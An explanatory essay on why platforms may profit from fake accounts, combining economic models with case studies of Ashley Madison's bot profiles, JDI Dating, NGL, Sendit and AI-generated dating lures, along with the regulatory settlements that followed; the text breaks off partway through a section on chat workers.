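# When platforms profit from the fake accounts they are supposed to police

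## How a platform can earn money from fake accounts

A fake account appears to belong to someone who does not exist or who does not control it. Social networks, dating services and marketplaces all have them, often in huge numbers. *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that Facebook shut down 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2022. Finding and removing them falls mostly to the companies that run the services, because hardly anyone else can see the sign-up details, private messages and payments. Those companies can also earn money from fake accounts, which gives them a reason to search less thoroughly than their members would like.

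A company's role in a fake account on its platform depends on who made it. An operator-made account is one the company creates itself, usually to make the service look busier or to start conversations with members. A third-party fake account is made by an outsider, such as a romance scammer or a dealer in followers, and the company either removes it or leaves it up. Either kind may be a synthetic account, which means that software, today usually generative AI, produced its profile, pictures or messages. A bot is an account that software operates, whether or not it deceives anyone. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) points out that news organisations run bots on Twitter (now X) to post each new article. Many fake accounts, on the other hand, are operated by people.

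### Subscriptions, advertising and user numbers

A platform earns money from fake accounts most directly when they lead free members to buy subscriptions. Many dating services let people join free, then charge them to read or answer messages, through either a monthly fee or credits spent on each message. A free member who hears from an attractive stranger has a reason to pay. The industry calls this step from free to paying "conversion", and the company earns the same amount whether or not the stranger is real. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, created fake profiles of women for this purpose and called them engager profiles. Gieselmann and Rasch (2021), in *Platform Investment Incentives*, describe a small industry of "chat moderators", freelancers whom specialist firms supply to dating sites to talk to members through invented profiles. Scammers who message free members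 in search of victims can also increase sales, without the company having to pay them.

Fake accounts can earn a platform advertising revenue by viewing or clicking on ads, or by placing them. When an advertiser pays by the view or click, the platform collects its fee for fake activity unless someone notices that no customer was there. Wilbur and Zhu's *Click Fraud* cites an industry group's estimate that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in the third quarter of 2007 may have been fraudulent. A fraudster who uses a fake account to advertise a bogus investment also pays the platform, and Meta's income from scam advertisements shows that such customers can matter even to one of the largest advertising businesses.

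Fakes also make a platform look bigger than it is. Advertisers choose where to spend partly by audience size, investors value a young company partly by how fast it adds users, and new members join platforms they think are popular. A company that counts fakes among its users and then deletes them has to report the drop. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* says that firm proof of the true number of automated accounts on Twitter could have badly hurt the company's earnings. This pressure also affects the staff who remove fakes. "Company-level metrics like growth and engagement are in opposition with content moderation," one interviewee says in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of the people and incentives behind the review and removal of harmful material.

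Some fake accounts can benefit real users. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish, 2024) studies "airdrop farmers", people who open many accounts to collect the sign-up rewards that new services, especially cryptocurrency projects, hand out. If claiming a reward requires activity that improves the service, and farmers can supply that activity more cheaply than ordinary users, then screening out every farmer can lower the company's profit and leave real users worse off. This result depends on the activity itself being valuable, so it does not extend to messages from invented women, which have no value to the men who pay to read them.

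### What pushes a company to remove them

Members who discover that they have been talking to fake accounts tend to leave and to tell others. Advertisers eventually notice too, because fake accounts don't buy anything. Huang and Liu begin with a microblogger who had 3.8 million followers on Weibo, the Chinese social network, and posted an advertisement there in October 2019. Within 50 minutes it had 121,000 views and thousands of likes, but it produced no sales. An advertiser with that experience will pay less next time or go elsewhere.

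The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive business practices and take them to court. In 2019, its case against Devumi, a seller of fake followers, ended in a $2.5 million penalty.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an obstacle to private lawsuits because it generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. It does not protect a company from liability for its own content, so a platform that writes the fake messages itself has a much weaker defense than one that only carries them.

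In August 2026, Meta was relying on Section 230 to end a lawsuit over fake investment ads that used the faces of real financial advisers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). A month later, three users in Florida, Georgia and Illinois brought a class action over fraudulent crypto ads, alleging that Meta actively helped to create, place and target them (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). If a court accepted that allegation, Meta would find it harder to argue that the ads were somebody else's content.

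There is a reasonable argument that these pressures are enough to make a sensible company police itself. A loyal member brings in years of fees or advertising revenue, while a deceived one may bring in only a month's. Large advertisers measure their sales and can take their budgets to a competitor. Companies do spend heavily on the problem. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) notes that Mark Zuckerberg promised in 2019 to spend 5% of Facebook's revenue, or $3.7 billion, on content moderation. In 2005 Google's finance chief said that click fraud potentially "threatens our business model", which suggests that the company did not expect to profit from it. *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008) supports the argument with a formal model in which better filtering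 of false clicks benefits search engines, advertisers and the websites that carry the ads, so a search engine has its own reasons to invest in filtering.

The argument is strongest when customers can see what the company does. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a marketplace where buyers observe how thoroughly the platform checks its sellers and account for all the possible harm before they buy. Buyers offer less on a lax marketplace, so the platform earns less on every sale, and legal liability adds nothing to its existing incentive to check sellers. If anything, it checks more than would be best for society.

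Few services that have a problem with fakes meet those two conditions. A member of a dating site cannot see how many scammers the company removed last week, and may never learn that the person who stopped replying was a scammer. Knowledge at Wharton quotes a professor, Hosanagar, who thought that social networks had too little incentive to clamp down on fake followers because such accounts suited them. He also warned that the long-term consequences would be "dramatic". Both can be true, because a company can take the income for a long time before the consequences arrive.

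### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice turns on. The numbers here are made up and describe no real company.

Suppose that fake accounts on a dating service send 100,000 messages a month, each to a different free member. Half a percent of the recipients subscribe in order to reply, at $40 each, which brings in $20,000. Some other recipients recognise the fake and quit for good, and each of them would have been worth $150 to the company over time. The company breaks even when the lost value equals the new income, at about 133 people, or 0.13% of recipients. More generally, tolerance pays as long as

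share who quit < (share who subscribe × price) ÷ value of a lost member.

If 0.2% quit, the company loses $30,000 to gain $20,000, so removing the fakes is more profitable. If AI then makes the fakes more convincing, more people believe them, so 0.8% subscribe, and fewer see through them, so only 0.1% quit.

| Fakes | Subscribe | Income | Quit | Loss | Result of tolerating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
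| Crude | 0.5% | $20,000 | 0.2% | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Convincing | 0.8% | $32,000 | 0.1% | $15,000 | +$17,000 |

Tolerating fakes is again profitable by a wide margin, and either change alone would have been enough. If 0.8% subscribe and 0.2% still quit, the company comes out $2,000 ahead. If 0.5% subscribe and 0.1% quit, it comes out $5,000 ahead. Better deception changes both rates at once, so cheap generative AI could eliminate a company's good commercial reasons to remove fakes, even if its management and morals stay the same.

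A large enough fine can make it cheaper for the company to remove the convincing fakes, which earn it $204,000 a year, than to keep them. If its lawyers think there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a regulator will act, the fine has to exceed about $2 million.

The example favors the argument for self-policing in at least one respect, since it assumes that managers know the share who quit. In practice, the $40 payments appear in this month's accounts, with a record of which message prompted them. The $150 doesn't appear there because the platform never receives it, and people who leave rarely say why. The example also ignores the cost of removal. Stricter verification, meaning a check by payment, document, face scan or other means that an account belongs to a real or identified person, costs money and drives away some honest members. On the other hand, members may not leave at a steady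 rate, and one newspaper investigation might drive away thousands in a week.

### What economic models predict

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model an online marketplace where the platform earns a commission on each sale and labels every seller good or bad. Bad sellers take the money and deliver nothing. When accurate labelling neither costs nor saves the platform money, it earns the most by labelling every good seller correctly and some bad ones as good, because it also collects commission on the bad sellers' sales. Its revenue rises with the share of bad sellers it mislabels, up to a threshold at which buyers stop trusting the labels and revenue suddenly drops to zero. With the values used in the paper's main illustration, and with every good seller correctly labelled, that threshold works out at about 46%. The risk of losing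 customers therefore limits the mislabelling but still leaves room for a lot of it. If the platform can set its commission freely, as a dominant one might, the most profitable plan may instead be to charge more and pay for accurate labels.

For advertising, the classic treatment is Wilbur and Zhu's. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, had suggested in 2006 that click fraud would correct itself because advertisers would bid less: "there is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." In Wilbur and Zhu's model, two advertisers bid for a single ad slot, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid for each click. Schmidt's claim holds in the model under one strict condition, that both advertisers know exactly how many clicks will be false. They then lower their bids in proportion, and the search engine's revenue does not change. An advertiser that would have paid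 $1 a click for 100 real clicks instead pays 80 cents a click for 125 clicks, of which 25 are false, and the bill is $100 in either case.

Advertisers do not know how much fraud there is, though, and once Wilbur and Zhu allow for that, the result depends on competition. When the bidders are alike, the winner makes little profit, so it caps its budget to guard against false clicks, and the search engine's revenue falls. When one bidder values the slot far more than its rival, as a hotel chain might value a search for its own name, it will not risk losing the slot, so it sets no cap and pays for whatever clicks arrive. The search engine then earns more than it would if the amount of fraud were known. Weak policing is therefore most likely where advertisers cannot measure the fraud and have no alternative. Wilbur and Zhu suggest that a neutral outside party should audit the detection systems.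 Their model covers only search ads, but the same reasoning applies fairly well to a social network that sells access to an audience that may be partly fake.

Liu and colleagues compare platforms funded by advertising with platforms funded by subscriptions. Their model concerns offensive posts by real people rather than fake accounts, so it is only an analogy. Each post is rated for extremeness from 0 to 1, and the platform deletes every post above a cut-off it chooses. An advertising platform wants as many users as possible, while a subscription platform also cares about how much each user will pay. As a result, the advertising platform is more likely to moderate, but it does so less strictly. If *v* is the value a user gets from reading agreeable posts, the best cut-off is √(2*v*) for the advertising platform and √(2*v*/3) for the subscription platform. When *v* is 0.3, the advertising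 platform deletes everything above 0.77 and the subscription platform deletes everything above 0.45.

They also find that an advertising platform may not gain from better detection technology, because it can shrink the platform's user base, whereas a subscription platform always gains. On this account, executives who blame poor moderation on immature technology are leaving out part of the explanation. As rough support, the three researchers looked at 103 social media platforms and found that those funded by advertising tended to have looser written policies.

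Subscription services are not necessarily safer than other platforms when it comes to fake accounts. In the model, offensive posts make a service less pleasant to read, so people will pay less for it, and a company that charges for access has a reason to delete them. But a fake account that writes to free members of a dating site brings in subscriptions, at least until the members find out.

Hua and Spier consider services that people join free and that charge businesses to reach them, as social networks do. They predict that if harmful businesses cannot be made to pay for the damage they do, and the platform is not liable either, it will let them in and spend nothing on finding them, since they pay like any other customer. Making the platform liable for part of the damage gives it a reason to look for them. Huang and Liu likewise predict that a platform that cares only about profit will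 make no effort against the fake followers that influencers buy. Inflated counts draw in more real followers for advertisers to reach, while checks cost money and annoy honest users.

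## Ashley Madison: fake women made by the company

Ashley Madison's owner, Avid Life Media of Toronto, made its own fake accounts, whereas in most of these models outsiders make the fakes and the platform decides how hard to look for them. The public knows an unusual amount about how the company did this because hackers calling themselves the Impact Team broke into its network and, in August 2015, published member data, source code and internal emails.

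Ashley Madison opened in 2002 and never had enough women. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), people in the United States had created nearly 19 million profiles, and about five in six were male.

### How an engager profile worked

A man could join, search, look at photographs and receive "winks" for free, but he needed credits to send a message, start a live chat or give a virtual gift. Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015) reports that a package of credits cost $60 to $290. *The Rise of Speculative Devices* (Light, 2016) reports that the first message to a given member cost 5 credits, half an hour of chat cost 30, and a gift cost 20 to 50. Women paid nothing to write to men, so the company's income depended on men having somebody to write to.

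The FTC alleged that staff built new profiles from the profile details and photographs of members who had not used the site for at least a year. New York's attorney general, quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2016), said that the company cropped or hid the faces in these photographs but left the bodies.

When a new member signed up, a welcome message promised him "thousands of women" in his city. If he clicked the link below it, engager profiles appeared in his search results. The company then used these profiles to send him winks, automated replies and stock messages. According to the FTC, the company sent these to members who had no credits, so a man had to pay before he could answer. The profiles held the same kinds of information as real ones, and he had no way to tell them apart.

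Gizmodo, a technology news site whose editor-in-chief Annalee Newitz led the reporting, found in the leaked code that the system had two parts. One was a stock of fake profiles, which staff called "angels" or "hosts". The other was a program, the engager, that picked a profile and wrote to a man in its name. Its opening lines came from a short list that included "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". Programmers staggered the start times so that the bots would not all appear at once, and they wanted a chat bot for every state that had non-paying men. They also set Avid's software for removing spam accounts to skip the bots.

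Much of the work behind the profiles was manual. In a July 2013 email that appears in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, a manager reported that 500 angels for India were complete, with 298 photographs, that the company had hired someone for Japan, and that a translation firm had the files for the Netherlands. An employee told a colleague not to reuse photographs even in different states, because members travel and might notice. Noel Biderman, the chief executive, complained that an attempt to streamline production had cost more than hiring people to write the profiles and had produced worse ones. Generative AI has since made this kind of writing very cheap. Newitz (2024), in *This changes everything*, links Ashley Madison's bots to the AI-generated nonsense now common on Facebook.

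The company did disclose the practice, though in terms and conditions that ran to more than 10,000 words. Light found a statement there that the company might create profiles to interact with "guests", its word for non-paying users. According to the terms, these profiles "are NOT conspicuously identified as such" and never wrote to paying members. The claim about paying members looks doubtful, because Gizmodo found code for a bot that apparently served only buyers of the "guaranteed affair", a premium package with a refund for men who met nobody in three months. To qualify for the refund, a man had to keep sending messages and gifts, which used up most of his credits.

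### How many of the women were real

The FTC counted 28,417 engager profiles on the site in 2014, all but three of them female. Gizmodo found 70,572 host accounts in the leaked database, of which 70,529 were female. Neither source explains the gap, but they were probably counting different things. The FTC's number covers only 2014, when the company stopped using engagers in the United States. The database dates from 2015, covers every country, and may well have kept hosts that bots no longer used.

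Even the larger number is only 1.3% of the 5.5 million female profiles in the database. Light, drawing on a map that the software developer Jake Perkowski made, puts the share at no more than 5% in any country. Yet about 20 million of the site's 31 million men had received mail from a bot, and bots had opened a chat with about 11 million. That is roughly 290 men for each host account. The percentage of accounts that are fake is therefore a poor guide to how often a member will meet one. (Light gives the 20 million as a number of messages, but the database field stores only the latest contact with each member, so it counts men. The number of messages must have been much higher.)

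Newitz had first read these same fields very differently. On August 26, 2015, Gizmodo reported that perhaps 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to real, active women. The estimate relied in part on three columns of dates whose names ended in "last_time", which Newitz took to show when members had last checked their messages, replied or chatted. More than 20 million men and about 1,500 women had a date for checking messages, while 11 million men and 2,409 women had one for chatting.

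Avid Life responded on August 31 that the journalist had made "incorrect assumptions about the meaning of fields" in the data (Reisinger, 2015, *Ashley Madison and women*). The company also said that women had sent 2.8 million messages in the previous week, and that in the first half of the year there were 1.2 men who paid to write to women for every woman who actively used her account.

Newitz withdrew the estimate the same day. Perkowski and an anonymous reader had traced the columns through the source code and found that the software filled them in whenever a bot contacted a member. The figures of 20 million men and 1,500 women counted the members bots had written to, and the second was so small because bots rarely wrote to women. The code referred to about 550 data tables, but the hackers had released only four, and none of those recorded what real people did, so the leak did not show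 how many real women used the site. Dozens of readers wrote to Newitz about their experiences there, and many of the women said they had enjoyed it for years.

The company was right about the error, but its own ratio is hard to interpret. It leaves out men who had not paid, and most had not. About 1.4 million people in the United States bought anything between 2002 and 2015, compared with 15.8 million male profiles. Engagers were also still running in much of the world that August. Avid Life declined to comment beyond its statement, so outsiders could not tell whether the 2.8 million included engagers' messages. A year later, new executives gave the ratio of men to women as five to one.

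### What the fakes earned

The best-known figure comes from company emails. According to Gizmodo, as quoted in Salon, 80% of first purchases resulted from a man trying to contact a bot or reading a message from one. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* divides this into 59% who bought credits after a bot contacted them and 21% who bought them to write to a fake profile they believed was real.

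The figure shows what a man was doing when he paid, but not whether he would have paid without the bots. If no bot had written to him, he might have left the site, or he might have bought credits to write to a real woman. Bots had also written to about two thirds of all the men in the database, so many purchases would have followed a bot's message even if the messages had no effect. The 80% covers only first purchases, and Avid Life said in 2015 that 70% of its revenue came from repeat purchases. If both numbers held at the same time, first purchases connected with engagers made up about 24% of revenue. The engagers' full contribution could be larger, because a man persuaded by a bot to buy once may buy again.

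A change in Canada provides better evidence because it comes closer to an experiment. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* reproduces a graph from an April 2012 email thread between Biderman and the chief operating officer, Rizwan Jiwan. Avid switched the engagers off in Canada in early 2011, and revenue fell sharply. When it switched them on again 14 months later, revenue rose 84%, from roughly $60,000 a month to $110,500. The conversion rate, shown in a second graph from the thread, fell and rose in the same way.

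This is more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after comparison because revenue fell when the bots stopped and rose when they returned, so a coincidence would have to happen twice. Conversion moved with revenue, as expected if the bots worked by persuading free members to pay. Whatever their statistical quality, the graphs are also evidence of what managers knew. By April 2012 the chief executive had a chart in his inbox linking the fake women to the company's income.

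The graphs are much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. They cover one country, with no matching figures for a place where the engagers stayed on, so a change in prices or advertising at about the same time could account for part of the jump. The fourteen-month pause that began in early 2011 ended in March or April 2012, and the email thread dates from April 26, so Jiwan and Biderman were looking at two months of results at most. Those months may have been unusually good, because the engagers could contact more than a year's worth of free members who had never heard from one. It was also too early to see how many men would later recognise the trick and leave for good. The amounts are also oddly low. Sales of $110,500 a month come to $1.3 million a year, which is very little for the company's home country when the whole company took in $115.5 million in 2014. The chart may have tracked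 only some kinds of sale.

Revenue after the practice ended suggests a smaller effect. Avid had removed engagers from its largest market by August 2014, but its 2015 revenue was $109 million, only about 6% less than the year before, even though the company was hacked in 2015. If engagers had produced nearly half of sales, one would expect a steeper fall. The comparison is imperfect because men who were already customers could have kept buying, and growth elsewhere could have hidden a loss. The FTC also alleged that engagers led people to upgrade only until April 2013, more than a year before the company stopped using them, so some of the income may have disappeared earlier.

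My reading of the evidence would not meet a court's standards, but the direction of the effect seems clear. Its size is uncertain, since these numbers are compatible with anything from a few percent of revenue to almost half.

### From denial to settlement

The company had a chance to admit the practice before the hack. A man in Orange County, California, grew suspicious when women who had never looked at his profile kept asking whether he was online, and he complained to the state's attorney general. *How Ashley Madison conned users into paying to flirt with fembots* (Reed, 2015) reports that when that office asked for an explanation, Avid blamed "criminal elements" for the fake profiles and offered refunds to anyone who had paid to flirt with one. Meanwhile, Salon's extracts from Gizmodo describe emails in which Biderman and various lawyers discussed how to disclose the bots without admitting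 wrongdoing. Avid was blaming outsiders for accounts it had made itself. The story was plausible because real scammers do use dating sites, and a member or an official without access to the company's systems could hardly have disproved it.

Biderman had left by the time the company confirmed the practice in July 2016. Its new managers had commissioned a report from the accounting firm Ernst & Young and shared it with Reuters, whose article Fortune published as *Infidelity Website Ashley Madison Is Facing an FTC Investigation*. The accountants confirmed that computer programs had impersonated women and started conversations with paying customers, which is further reason to doubt the promise in the terms and conditions. They also found that Avid had ended the practice in Australia, Canada and the United States during 2014 and everywhere else by late 2015, though some American users kept exchanging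 messages with foreign bots until then. The new president, James Millership, told Digital Trends that he understood bots to be "widespread in the industry". The FTC had already settled with another operator, JDI Dating, over similar messages.

In December 2016 the company, by then renamed ruby Corp., settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia. Section 230 would have been little help to the company, since its own staff had made the fake profiles. Only one of the FTC's five counts concerned those profiles. The others dealt with poor data security, a security award the company had never received, and a $19 "Full Delete" service that left customers' data on its servers.

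The settlement was for $17.5 million, but the company paid $1,657,000, half to the FTC and half to the states. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Owner of Ashley Madison Enters Settlement*, the authorities suspended the rest because ruby had shown through financial documents that it could not pay more. Five months earlier, though, its executives had told Reuters that they expected revenue of about $80 million that year, with an operating margin of 35% to 40% before interest, tax and depreciation. Millership also said they had roughly $50 million to spend on acquisitions or partnerships. That money may have come with conditions, and the company was also facing class actions. If a court finds that ruby misstated its finances to the FTC, the suspended part of the FTC's judgment becomes due immediately.

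The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) bars ruby from misleading American users about how much it uses engager profiles, whether it created the profiles they see, and how many real users, and real women, the site has. For 20 years, ruby must keep records, including customer complaints, and have an outsider assess its data security every two years. The order does not prohibit making engager profiles, so a clearly labelled one could be lawful under it. The states went further. Nebraska's attorney general reported that the company had also agreed "to not create fake profiles".

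### What it paid and what it may have gained

No public document gives the total the company earned from engagers. In Canada alone, the restart brought in about $50,500 more a month, and 33 months of that gain would cover everything ruby paid to the American authorities.

The only annual U.S. revenue the FTC published is $47.4 million, for 2015. The practice had officially ended there by then, so the figure is only a rough guide to a typical year. The table applies three possible shares to it: a deliberately low 5%, the 24% that follows from the company's statements about purchases, and the 46% that the Canadian chart implies.

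| Share of US revenue due to engagers | Income per year | Time to earn the $1.66 million paid | Time to earn the full $17.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.4 million | 8 months | 7 years |
| 24% | $11.4 million | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| 46% | $21.8 million | 4 weeks | 10 months |

Even on the lowest assumption, the company would have recovered its payment in less than a year. At 5%, the full $17.5 million judgment would have been a real deterrent, since three years of engagers would have brought in only about $7 million. At 24% or more, they would have brought in roughly twice the judgment or more. These figures are revenues, not profits. The settlement also covered the security failures, so the comparison if anything overstates what ruby paid for the fake women.

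The FTC and ruby used a lower estimate of the harm, agreeing to treat $8.75 million as the consumer injury alleged in the complaint for the purpose of reviving the suspended judgment. American customers had paid $2.4 million for Full Delete between December 2012 and December 2015. If the estimate includes those fees, at most $6.4 million of it can be attributed to engagers. However, the two sides negotiated the $8.75 million figure, and the FTC did not publish a calculation behind it.

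Customers got somewhat more from a private class action. In July 2017 ruby agreed to pay $11.2 million while denying wrongdoing, according to Fortune's *Ashley Madison Parent Settles Data Breach Suit* (2017). The suit was mainly about the data breach, but people who believed in good faith that they had spent credits on engagers or bots could also file claims, according to a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

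Ashley Madison's largest loss was in revenue. Executives said the breach had cost the company more than a quarter of its revenue, and their forecast for 2016 was $29 million below the 2015 figure. Most of the decline probably reflects members' fear of exposure, since the hackers had published customers' names along with the evidence about the bots. The business survived and reported 5.3 million new accounts for 2018. It said these included 1.11 active women for every active paying man, but that ratio excludes men who had not paid.

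## Fake messages that sell upgrades: JDI Dating, NGL, Sendit and SuccessfulMatch

Ashley Madison needed photographs, written profiles and translators for its engagers. Other companies have made the same kind of sale with much less work, and two of them used little more than a list of one-line messages.

### JDI Dating's "Virtual Cupids"

JDI Dating, an English company, ran 18 dating sites, including cupidswand.com and flirtcrowd.com. In October 2014, two years before Ashley Madison's settlement, it settled the first case that the FTC (2014) brought against an online dating service. According to the agency, people who set up a free profile immediately began to receive messages from members who seemed to live nearby and want to meet. The new users could not reply without a subscription, which cost $10 to $30 a month. Almost all of these messages came from profiles that JDI had generated by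 computer and called Virtual Cupids.

JDI did mark the fakes, with a tiny "VC" logo that it explained only in its terms and conditions. The FTC (2014) published a sample profile, "HeidiHi" from Arlington Heights, on its business blog and added an arrow so that readers could find the logo. The consumer group Truth in Advertising found that flirtcrowd.com's terms described the Cupids as part of "an effort to promote broader user, member and/or subscriber activity".

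JDI's subscriptions renewed automatically, so one purchase prompted by a fake message could bring in months of income. The FTC alleged that JDI often kept billing people who had tried to cancel. It therefore also sued under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires online sellers to disclose renewal terms, get the customer's consent and make it simple to stop the charges.

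JDI neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid $616,165, equal to between 20,500 and 61,600 monthly fees. ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles* reported that JDI had agreed to stop using fake profiles, but the court order it negotiated with the FTC allowed them if JDI told people before they enrolled, in a notice they could not avoid seeing, that some messages would come from computer-generated profiles. Few people would knowingly pay to answer a fake profile, so an honest notice might have worked almost as well as a ban, provided somebody checked that JDI was giving it. The order required only one routine compliance report, a year later, plus notice of changes such as a sale of the company.

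### NGL

NGL and Sendit are phone apps for collecting anonymous messages from friends. A user picks a prompt such as "ask me anything" and posts a link to it on Instagram or Snapchat so friends can reply without giving their names. Both apps are free, but their companies sold weekly subscriptions that promised to reveal who sent the messages. Many users were teenagers or children.

The authorities accused both companies of sending messages themselves. The companies needed no profiles or photographs for this, because the messages were anonymous and recipients had to guess which friend had sent them. The design of the apps therefore saved more labor than any advance in AI did.

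NGL, short for "not gonna lie", launched in December 2021, and fewer than 1,000 people downloaded it in the first six months. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed jointly with the Los Angeles District Attorney, the company began replying automatically whenever a user posted a prompt. It wrote more than 1,000 messages, including "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", and sent them millions of times. Millions of people downloaded the app in June and July 2022, and at times it was reportedly the most downloaded in Apple's store.

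The FTC links this growth to the fake messages. These messages reach only people who already have the app, so they cannot directly attract new users, but they can encourage existing users to post their links again, so that more friends see them. Joao Figueiredo, one of the founders, wrote that some people shared their link every day and received only fake questions. However, NGL was also recruiting popular high school students to promote the app in the same months, and the complaint provides no way to separate the two effects.

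NGL put a button under each message inviting the user to find out "who sent this", even when NGL had sent the message itself. The subscription, NGL Pro, cost $9.99 a week until July 2022 and $6.99 after that. Subscribers received "hints" such as the time of the message, the type of phone and sometimes the sender's rough location, but never a name. The FTC alleged that some of the hints were false. The company's product lead texted the founders "Lol suckers" when one customer complained.

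Other internal messages show managers weighing the same trade-off as the invented dating service in the first section. Figueiredo noticed that users in countries where English was not the main language were more likely to quit, because the fakes were in English and easy to spot. In July 2022 an employee asked why the company was still sending them when so many reviews complained. Raj Vir, the chief executive, told the team to keep sending them but add a small line saying they came "from team NGL". Figueiredo would have preferred to make the fakes "a lot smarter and way harder to find out we sent them". NGL added the line around August, and Figueiredo observed that people did not take it to mean the message was automated.

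He also thought that many of the harassment complaints were really about the fake questions. At the time, NGL was advertising "world class AI content moderation" as a way to protect teenagers from bullying.

NGL and its founders settled in July 2024 for $5 million, with $4.5 million going to refunds and $500,000 to the District Attorney's office as a civil penalty. According to the FTC, the order bars them from offering the app to anyone under 18 and from misrepresenting who sent a message. At $6.99 a week, fewer than 14,000 subscribers would have paid the company $5 million in a year.

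Customers have waited a long time for their share. The FTC did not announce the claims process until January 2026. Claims closed on April 6, and the FTC expected to send payments before the end of the year. In June, it still listed the case as pending. To qualify, a customer must have paid for NGL Pro between January 2022 and July 2024 and have "experienced unauthorized charges". Read literally, these terms exclude someone who knowingly bought a subscription because of a fake message and cancelled it in time.

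### Sendit

Sendit may have been the model for NGL. Its owner, Iconic Hearts of Santa Monica, launched it in 2018 and allegedly began sending fake messages in early 2021, before NGL existed. Both companies' lists of fake messages include "I know what you did" and "have you done drugs".

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Iconic Hearts and its founder, Hunter Rice, in September 2025 after a referral from the FTC. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the company sent at least 279 million fake messages, which the company called "engagement posts", from a list of just over 175. One person could write that many messages in a day, and each was sent about 1.6 million times on average.

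The best evidence that the messages were fake comes from a test in November 2023. A user shared a Sendit prompt privately, so nobody else could see it, and still received three messages, one of them complimenting the user's smile. The user then bought Sendit's subscription, the Diamond Membership, to find out who had sent them. Sendit gave the same hint for all three, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone.

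The membership usually cost $8.99 or $9.99 a week. Even when a message came from a real friend, Sendit generally charged members another $29.99 to reveal the sender's name, so the first name cost about $40 in total. The department says the company made "tens of millions of dollars" from members to whom it had falsely promised the senders' identities. That figure includes people who were curious about genuine messages, so it is unknown how much the fake messages earned, as it was at Ashley Madison.

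Apple could have acted much sooner than the government. In February 2022, after many complaints and refund requests, it threatened to remove Sendit from its store. Rice allegedly promised that real people would send every message, but the fake messages continued and the app stayed in the store. In July 2022, Apple also warned NGL about unclear prices, and NGL responded with minor changes such as a slightly darker font. Apple normally takes a commission on in-app purchases, so it probably earned money from both apps' subscriptions while policing the apps.

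The FTC told Iconic Hearts in July 2023 that it was under investigation, but the company allegedly kept sending unlabelled fake messages for more than a year afterwards.

These are still allegations, and the FTC listed the case as pending in January 2026. Iconic Hearts did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A settlement the size of NGL's would take at most a quarter of the alleged revenue. The company's handling of children's data may be the bigger threat to it, because a court can impose up to $53,088 for each violation of the children's privacy rule, and more than 116,000 users reported in 2022 that they were under 13. Section 230 should do little to protect Iconic Hearts from the claims about fake messages, just as it would have done little to protect Ashley Madison.

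### SuccessfulMatch and AI-generated lures

JDI, NGL and Sendit sent fake messages to people who had already signed up. In a more recent case, fake posts on other companies' platforms attract new users. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (Le Roux, 2026), an investigation for the network analysis company Graphika, describes social media posts that use AI-generated or AI-enhanced pictures and videos to advertise people supposedly looking for a partner. The posts lead to 26 dating-themed websites for groups such as older people, wealthy singles or particular ethnicities, where users risk losing money in fees and control over their personal data.

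Graphika found that the pictures and videos used as lures were convincing at a glance, but many contained flaws that showed they were fake on closer inspection. It also found that many dating sites led to a smaller number of destination sites. An operator with that arrangement loses little if a social network blocks one address or users learn to distrust one brand.

Le Roux identifies SuccessfulMatch.com as the site behind the network, but it is less clear who ultimately runs it. The investigation calls SuccessfulMatch "U.S.-operated" but calls the scam as a whole "Chinese-operated". Both could be accurate if a business based in the United States is managed partly from China, but they don't establish who receives the money.

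SuccessfulMatch's members had accused its operator of passing their personal information, including whether they had HIV or another sexually transmitted disease, to other dating sites. Le Roux also cites a 2014 court case in which plaintiffs won $15 million over a leak of their medical information to "over 1,000 similar websites". The award was about 24 times what JDI paid that year. If the number of websites is right, large networks of near-identical dating sites existed long before generative AI, which has added a supply of attractive strangers to advertise them.

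These strangers can belong to both categories of fake account. If a dating business makes them, they are operator-made fakes for that business but third-party fakes for the social network where they appear. If the business pays to promote them, the social network earns money too, as Meta does from scam advertisements.

The use of AI for this purpose appears to have spread quickly. Graphika found little generative AI in the romance scams it studied for a 2025 report. Since then, le Roux writes, it has increasingly seen scammers switch from impersonating celebrities and stealing profile pictures to inventing detailed personas.

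### Have language models replaced paid chat workers?

Dating services that charge by the message make money by keeping conversations going. Stock lines like Sendit's cost almost nothing to send, but they don't work once the recipient replies and expects a sensible answer. Freelance chat moderators can give one, but they have to be paid. A language model can hold the conversation at a cost much closer to that of a stock line, so these services have an obvious reason to switch.

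Some of the industry still uses real people. ICIJ (2026), an international consortium of investigative journalists, looked into a group of related dating sites after an anonymous "concerned victim" emailed it in October 2025. It reports that one woman, Maria, discovered that her relationship with a man called Dan had been faked to keep her engaged. After she ended it, the profiles and videos of two other models, one of them a gay film actor, drew her in twice more, and she paid for each click.

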